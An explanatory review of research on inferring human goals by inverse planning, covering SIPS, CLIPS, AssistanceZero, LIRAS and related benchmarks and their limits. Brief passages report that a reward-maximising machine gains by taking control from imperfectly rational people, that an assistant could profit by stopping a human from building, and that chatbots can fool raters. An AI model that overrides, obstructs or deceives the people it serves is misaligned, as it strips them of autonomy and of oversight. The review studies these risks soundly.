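In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Vikash Mansinghka, modeled mistakes as errors in a person's plans, where earlier models had treated them as errors in her actions. They assume bounded rationality, meaning that she chooses sensibly under limits of time, memory and computation. She plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again.

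Each time she plans, she draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations she will consider before she stops. In the main tests the average was 38. Very short and very long searches are both unlikely. She then searches by a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. Ordinary A* always examines the most promising state next, but the modelled person picks one at random, with better-looking states more likely:

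P(examine state s next) ∝ exp(−(cost of reaching s + estimated cost from s to the goal) / noise)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, except that it governs what she thinks about rather than what she does. When the budget runs out, she adopts the plan that leads to the last state she examined. She follows it until it ends or something unexpected happens, then draws a new budget.

The estimated cost matters because it can be wrong. In the maze tasks, it is the distance to the goal, ignoring locked doors. A state near the gem therefore looks promising even if a locked door makes it a dead end, and a person with a small planning budget may stop searching before she discovers this.

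Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers goals by running this model many times in parallel. It starts with a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a plan, usually ten for each possible goal. After every observation it goes through these steps:

1. It extends a guessed plan only if the plan has run out or did not anticipate the current state.
2. It multiplies the weight of each guess by how well the guess predicted what the person did.
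3. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies the good ones and drops the poor ones. It can also propose new goals near the person's current position, or new plans from the point where a guess went wrong.

The total weight of the guesses that share a goal approximates that goal's posterior probability. Older methods worked out the best action for every goal in every state in advance. SIPS avoids most of this work because an observer doesn't need to think further ahead than the person she is watching, as Mansinghka explained in *Building machines that better understand human goals* (Gordon, 2020).

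The paper's main example is a maze with three gems, where each key opens one door and then disappears. The player picks up a key, from which SIPS can infer little about the gem she wants. She walks past the door to the red gem, and SIPS drops red as a likely goal. She then ignores two more keys, turns towards the blue gem and unlocks the first of two doors in front of it, which leaves her without a key for the second. SIPS still infers that she wants the blue gem, because a short search that ignores doors would often produce this plan.

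Suppose the three gems are equally likely beforehand, and a player would spend the key like this with probability 0.3 if she wanted blue and 0.02 if she wanted either of the others. The posterior for blue is then 0.3/0.34, or 0.88, even though she can no longer get it. On the same trajectory, a Boltzmann model favoured red to the end. A third method, which assumes the person's goal is always still achievable, ended with all three gems equally likely.

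### Tests against observers and against the truth

In a pilot study, eight people (five, according to the supplement) judged the player's goal in ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. That version had the unrealistic advantage of receiving the trajectories in advance, so it could concentrate its calculations on the states the player would visit.

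Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often SIPS found the true goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through a trajectory, and its average time per step.

| Task | SIPS | Ordinary baseline | Baseline with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.55 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.01 s |
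| Block Words (5 goals) | 91%, 4.15 s | 56%, 63.6 s | 96%, 2.12 s |
| Intrusion detection (20 goals) | 87%, 28.0 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.00 s |

The ordinary baseline does no better than chance on keys and gems because the maze has about 100,000 states and the baseline's calculations never converge. Taxi has only 125 states, so the ordinary baseline works there and overtakes SIPS late in the trajectory. The baseline with advance access beats SIPS on all four tasks by then, but it is slower to identify the goal in keys and gems, where it was right 44% of the time a quarter of the way through, compared with 74% for SIPS. Running times are only a rough guide because the methods ran on different machines and in different programming languages. The number of states examined is a fairer comparison. In keys and gems, SIPS examined about 2,100 states and the ordinary baseline examined 250,000.

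The tests behind these figures barely cover failed plans, which are the reason for using SIPS. Most of the tasks don't allow irreversible failure, and the researchers switched off the step that proposes new goals and plans, though they say it is needed to handle highly inefficient and failed plans. The method that assumes every goal is still reachable was generally more accurate than SIPS, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation. The evidence that SIPS can infer goals from failed plans comes from the worked examples and the small pilot.

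The inefficient trajectories also came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. When the simulated players planned differently from that model, accuracy in keys and gems ranged from 53%, for players who gave up searching sooner, to 90%, for players who estimated distances better. In Block Words, accuracy fell to 43% for players with a very crude sense of progress. The main cause was their erratic behaviour, which revealed little about their goals. SIPS did no better (37%) even when it assumed the same crude sense of progress.

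In the most useful test for value alignment, the researchers told five people which goal to pursue, so they could compare SIPS's inferences with each person's real goal. SIPS ranked that goal first in 79% of the keys-and-gems trajectories and 73% of the Block Words trajectories. However, the researchers recorded each sequence of actions after the person had reached the goal, so these trajectories apparently include no failures.

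### Mistaken goals and slips

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the SIPS model to include two kinds of mistakes that don't come from planning too little. The person may briefly pursue a garbled version of her goal, or do something she did not intend, such as dropping a block.

In the first experiment, 18 people judged the goals of players in 16 keys-and-gems trajectories. In the second, 27 people watched someone stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 and 0.86, higher overall than those of the Boltzmann model or of versions with one kind of mistake removed. When someone stacked "paer", people and the full model inferred that the intended word was "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely, because spelling it from "paer" takes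 fewer moves.

The full model did not always perform best. In keys and gems, models that included only random slips did slightly better on trajectories that contained only slips. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on planning mistakes, probably because the person had to undo only one or two actions. Modelling the plan helps most when a mistake lasts a long time or cannot be undone.

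Participants could often infer the goal without being able to explain the error. They noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the flawed keys-and-gems trajectories and 70% of the flawed Block Words ones, but identified slips correctly only 20% of the time. So people's labels of one another's mistakes would not be enough to give a machine a reliable model of human error.

Other researchers have studied different limits, such as inattention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what a driver fails to pay attention to, and test their method on simulated drivers in real traffic scenarios.

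### From five goals to hundreds

The first published version of SIPS infers the goal from a short list written in advance. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list from Block Words and let the goal be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities.

Open-ended SIPS generates its own guesses by completing partial words, as a phone's autocomplete does, and then discards those that don't fit the person's actions. If someone stacks "i" on "nk", "pink" is a natural guess. If she then puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes a poor guess, because she would have to take the "t" off again.

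The researchers measured how much the model's guesses overlapped with those of 100 participants, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete agreement. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and word completion alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of one half of the participants overlapped with those of the other half by 0.44, so the model explains only part of how people guess. It matched participants best when it kept only two guesses at a time.

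Finding the right word was still hard. With two guesses, the model gave the true word an average probability of about 15%. According to Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement*, the model is fast, taking as little as 0.08 seconds per action, and is as accurate as exact inference over as many as 800 goals.

This problem is much easier than inferring values because the computer can use a dictionary to list every possible word, and it has a rough estimate of how common each one is. There is no such list of the things a person might care about.

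### How much the assumptions settle

SIPS relies on the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs, so it does not refute them. It assumes that the modelled person always plans towards her goal rather than against it, and that she always wants one of the listed gems rather than nothing. A player who uses her only key in front of the blue gem might want to keep the gem out of everyone's reach. SIPS would still infer that she wants the gem, because that is the closest goal on its list.

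SIPS offers a better assumption than random noise, and there is some evidence for it. If people share normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a model that agrees with human observers has probably captured some of them. The correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 are therefore more relevant here as evidence of shared assumptions than as a measure of accuracy. But people may not share these assumptions everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and all of Alanqary's participants were in the United States.

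Researchers can also check a model of human error on tasks where they already know the goal, as in the test with five people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on such tasks to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own aims as when following an experimenter's instructions. Researchers can't check that assumption in the same way, because they can't assign people their values.

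In a theoretical paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), show that what an observer can learn about someone's preferences depends heavily on what he assumes about her choices. She is still learning what she likes, as a new user of a film service might be. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, he can learn which option is best for her by predicting that she will repeat her last choice, but no method can reliably tell him how much she values the other options. If he assumes instead that her choices converge on Boltzmann rationality with a known β, he can also learn how much she values the others, because he can work out how much worse an option is from how often she picks it.

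### Helping people whose plans fail

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present SIPS as groundwork for value alignment. They argue that a machine should not take a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that she never wanted it. In Bayesian terms, failure is evidence against a goal only if someone with that goal would have been unlikely to fail in that way. They expect machines to face the same problem when people's practices differ from their ideals. Zhi-Xuan told Gordon that social media algorithms already exploit reflexive, unplanned use, and that better ones would help people avoid their bad habits. In Gordon's article, Russell called the work a step towards modelling how people actually get from preferences to behaviour.

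Mistakes are much harder to identify in everyday habits than in the gem game. A player who uses up her key has clearly made a planning error, because the experimenter knows which gem she wanted. Someone who spends two hours a night on social media may be failing to live as she wants, or may simply enjoy it. To tell which, a machine would need an assumption about her values as well as a model of her planning.

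A machine that infers that a person is making a mistake has a reason to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine maximising its estimate of a person's reward function gains by taking control from her whenever she is less than fully rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that even helpful systems could reduce people's autonomy, and ask designers to make sure that the people being helped consent.

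They are more worried about deliberate misuse. They think governments, militaries and the security industry are highly likely to adopt mature versions of the technology for surveillance or manipulation, and they warn that software for detecting "suspicious intent" could add to the over-policing of marginalised people. One of their test tasks, inferring which of 20 combinations of attacks an intruder is carrying out on a network, is already close to security work.

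## From 2024: assistants that infer goals from actions and words

SIPS only infers what someone wants. An assistant also has to decide what to do, but it has an advantage over a silent observer because people talk to it. What they say is often ambiguous. For example, someone in a maze with three red keys who asks "Can you pass me the red key?" expects the listener to work out which one she means from where she is heading.

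Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, introduced CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goals from their actions and words, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). They treat helping as an assistance game in which the human can also speak. Solving this game exactly is usually infeasible, so they fix a model of how the human behaves and look for an approximately best response to it.

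### How CLIPS works

The modelled human plans for both players. She might decide to unlock one door while the assistant fetches a key for another. She then carries out her part and expects the assistant to do the rest. Her choices follow the Boltzmann rule, with β uncertain, and she estimates costs by a limited search around the current state. Unlike the human in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen game, she does not consider what the assistant will conclude from her actions. This removes the circularity that made the game hard to solve, but it also means that she deliberately informs the assistant only through her words, never through her actions.

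When she speaks, she mentions a few of the steps she has planned. CLIPS writes each possible selection of steps as a short formal command, such as one for handing over key 1, which is blue. A language model then scores how likely her actual sentence is as a way of expressing that command. The language model never sees the maze and does no planning. Its score enters Bayes' rule next to the probability of her actions:

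P(goal, plan | her actions and words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(her actions | plan) × P(her words | plan)

The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions, even though the human's plan covers both players. Those actions come from the assistant's own decisions, so they aren't evidence of what the human wants. If an assistant that had so far stood still counted its own actions as evidence, it would infer that the human was following a plan that didn't need its help, which would give it a reason to keep standing still.

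CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose it gives the blue gem a probability of 0.6 and the green gem 0.4. Fetching key 1 leads to a total cost of 4 if she wants the blue gem and 12 if she wants the green one, while fetching key 2 leads to a total cost of 6 either way. The expected cost is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 for key 1 and 6 for key 2, so the assistant fetches key 2, even though key 1 is better for the more likely goal. Similarly, in one test problem, a player asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

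### What the tests of CLIPS measured

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems in a two-player version of the keys and gems gridworld, with four possible goals, and 25 in a simulated home, with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. A hundred people in the United States rated the gridworld problems, and each problem received 50 sets of ratings.

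| Method | Gridworld: probability given to the true goal | Gridworld: correlation with people's goal judgments | Home: probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – |

With four gems, random guessing would assign the true goal a probability of 0.25, so actions alone revealed very little. The size of the gaps depends on the problems, which the researchers designed to vary in how much the actions and words reveal. Even a perfect observer could not score 1, because several goals remain possible in some scenes. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, saw only the last frame of each animation, and its result is now only of historical interest.

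CLIPS was also better than the raters at choosing how to help. The best way of helping included 97% of the keys and doors it chose, compared with 83% of those the raters chose and 65% of those chosen by a program that carried out the instruction literally with the least effort. In one example, a player asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS picks up both, while the literal program picks up only the one she asked for.

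However, the tests of CLIPS used a simulated human who followed a joint plan to her goal, as CLIPS assumes people do, so they don't show how well it would work with a real person. CLIPS also lists every possible goal and command, which becomes impossible when there are too many.

CLIPS also cannot ask questions. In the example with two keys, an assistant that knew the goal would fetch key 1 for the blue gem and key 2 for the green one, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. That is 1.2 less than the best it can do while unsure, so asking "Which gem?" would be worthwhile if it cost less than 1.2. Even if CLIPS could ask, it would undervalue the question, because it scores each action as though the goal will be known immediately afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest fixing this by having the assistant plan over its own future beliefs.

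### AssistanceZero: learning how people behave

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object that human models based on planning, such as CLIPS, can behave very differently from real people. The group, which includes Russell and Dragan, also wanted to move beyond assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals.

Their game takes place in Minecraft. A human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might then gain by stopping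 the human from building.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The assistant's search depends on how many points a move will earn and what the human will do next. Neither is given, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network to predict both. For each location in the house, the network estimates the probability of each type of block, so nobody has to list every possible house.

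Training also required a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included help from an experienced player, and compared several ways of modelling them. The table shows four models' error in predicting people's actions when building alone (lower is better) and how fast the models built.

| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
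|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The first two models build far better than people do, and assistants trained with them performed worst. This supports the objection to assuming that people are rational or nearly so. It is weaker evidence against CLIPS, because CLIPS models a human who searches only a little way ahead, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a planner of that kind. Adding search to the imitation model improved it. Imitation alone predicted single actions slightly better than the combined model, but it fell behind real builders because its small errors accumulated. Assistants trained with the combined model were generally the best, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it for their main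 experiments.

They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 new participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a baseline assistant and with a human expert. The baseline had learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate the expert, much as developers train a chatbot before they apply human feedback. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the baseline's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the participant removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

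AssistanceZero was tested with real people who corrected it as they went, and CLIPS lacks this kind of evidence. But AssistanceZero can't take instructions, and it needs recordings of people whose goal is already known, a collection of typical houses and extensive simulated practice, all specific to this game. CLIPS can work in a new maze as soon as someone has written down the rules and the possible goals, and a user can read its posterior as a short list of gems.

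Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way, instead of with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a chatbot for answers that raters like. Raters can be fooled, and they usually judge one answer at a time, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant. In the proposed game, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would gain nothing by deceiving the user if the judge noticed.

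### Language models that write the agent model

CLIPS uses a language model for one small job, and a programmer still has to supply the rules and the goals. Tenenbaum wants language models to do more of this work, but not all of it. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he describes using them to translate ordinary language into probabilistic programs, which are code that simulates an uncertain world. He says of the language model, "It's not a means of general thinking. It's an interface". The thinking would happen in the programs. He believes this is also how thinking works in people, who have models of objects and of other minds before they can talk. In CBMM's *A Conversation with Josh Tenenbaum* (2022), recorded at a summer school, he described theory of mind as making inferences about the algorithms in other people's heads.

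Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), with Tenenbaum as one of the senior authors, put this division of labour into practice in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Their system, LIRAS, receives the instructions and pictures that participants in a psychology experiment would see. A small, fast language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the pictures one grid square at a time and writes code for the rules of the environment and for what the agent might want, believe or find costly. An extended version of SIPS then inverts the agent model.

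The researchers compared LIRAS with people's average judgments on the food trucks, on an astronaut who crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and on five versions of keys and gems. They also tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and a version in which the language model wrote the same code but then drew the conclusions itself. The table gives the correlations.

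| Judgment | LIRAS | Same code, inference by the language model | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gems: ordinary rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
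| Gems: keys open another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The middle column is the best evidence for Tenenbaum's view. Even with a complete model of the situation, Gemini 2.0 Flash could not infer mental states from actions. The results for one maze show what that inference contributes. When people knew that each key worked only once, they thought the player wanted gem B. When they learned that keys could be reused, they rated gems A and B about equally likely, as did LIRAS, but every other model gave B the highest rating.

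The last column is less favourable to Tenenbaum because o3 was ahead on three of the nine measures without an inverse planner, so it was doing some of the inference that he assigns to the programs. LIRAS also did not fully replace the researcher. The 2017 food-truck model, which Baker and colleagues wrote by hand, had a correlation of 0.91 for desires on nearly the same scenarios. LIRAS works only in grid-like worlds, and someone has to state rules that a person would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through buildings.

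Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), at the University of Toronto, divide the work differently in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* and use no planner. Their language model proposes hypotheses about what someone wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

Their main test adapts the food-truck scenario. Someone passes up Chinese and Mexican food to check on a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back for Chinese, so the right ranking of the person's preferences is Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave this ranking a probability of 1.2% when it answered directly and 48.4% within the Bayesian procedure, with 20 hypotheses to choose from. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the procedure gave the same ranking a probability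 of only 0.3%.

In 300 scenarios about people searching for things in a flat, the procedure raised GPT-4's accuracy at inferring goals from 34.0% to 67.5%, compared with 74.0% for people. Its accuracy was lowest, at 46.6%, when the person was acting on a false belief. Without a planner, nothing corrects the language model if it misjudges what someone with a false belief would do. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that the model's hypotheses may be stereotypes, which matters more for inferring what a person values than for inferring where she wants to have lunch.

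Moving the arithmetic out of the language model helped some of the smaller models substantially but made no difference to GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. Some of the benefit of outside structure may therefore disappear as language models improve.

### Language models on their own

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use what they know about other minds. The researchers put two or more AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may have to open a fridge and make sure a teammate in another room finds out. The researchers kept only tasks agents could solve when everyone had all the information, so failures should come from mishandling who knows what. At the end, they also asked each agent directly what the others knew.

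On the hard half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven language models tested solved any task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45.0% of the questions about beliefs correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models can report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. They examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. For example, one agent kept asking a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter.

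The results on the standard half complicate this conclusion. The table shows the average success rate per attempt for four of the models.

| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

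The two standard scores both average about 19% across all seven models, and both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. The gap appears only on the hard tasks. An AI agent generated those tasks from examples, 90% of which language models had already failed, so the low scores for acting partly reflect how the researchers built the test. Stronger models have also come out since. EnactToM shows that capable models in 2026 could still coordinate badly when knowledge was unevenly spread, but it included no inverse-planning system, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

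### How far inverse planning has scaled

In *2025 startup grant proposal*, Zhi-Xuan writes that language models struggle with planning and theory of mind, and that the rational alternative was held back by its computational demands and a lack of accessible software. Their doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), presents progress on both obstacles, including the work that let SIPS handle hundreds of possible goals faster than real time. The thesis also extends inverse planning from one person's goals to a society's norms. Agents assume that everyone around them follows a shared set of rules, infer the rules from what others do, and learn to cooperate from orders of magnitude less data than methods that don't model other agents.

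Hundreds of possible goals is far more than four gems, but far fewer than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. AssistanceZero can handle that many houses because it can guess a house block by block, and it's unclear how many human goals can be divided this way. The thesis also describes CLIPS as much more reliable than language models on their own. The 2024 comparison was with GPT-4V and other models of that period, so it doesn't show how CLIPS would compare with current ones.

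In January 2026, Zhi-Xuan, by then at the National University of Singapore, spoke in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* series. They presented rational inference over people's goals as a way to avoid the "jaggedness" of generative AI, its tendency to do well on one task and fail on another that looks no harder. They also argued that software that negotiates or trades on people's behalf will need a richer account of human values and rationality to preserve much of what matters to people.
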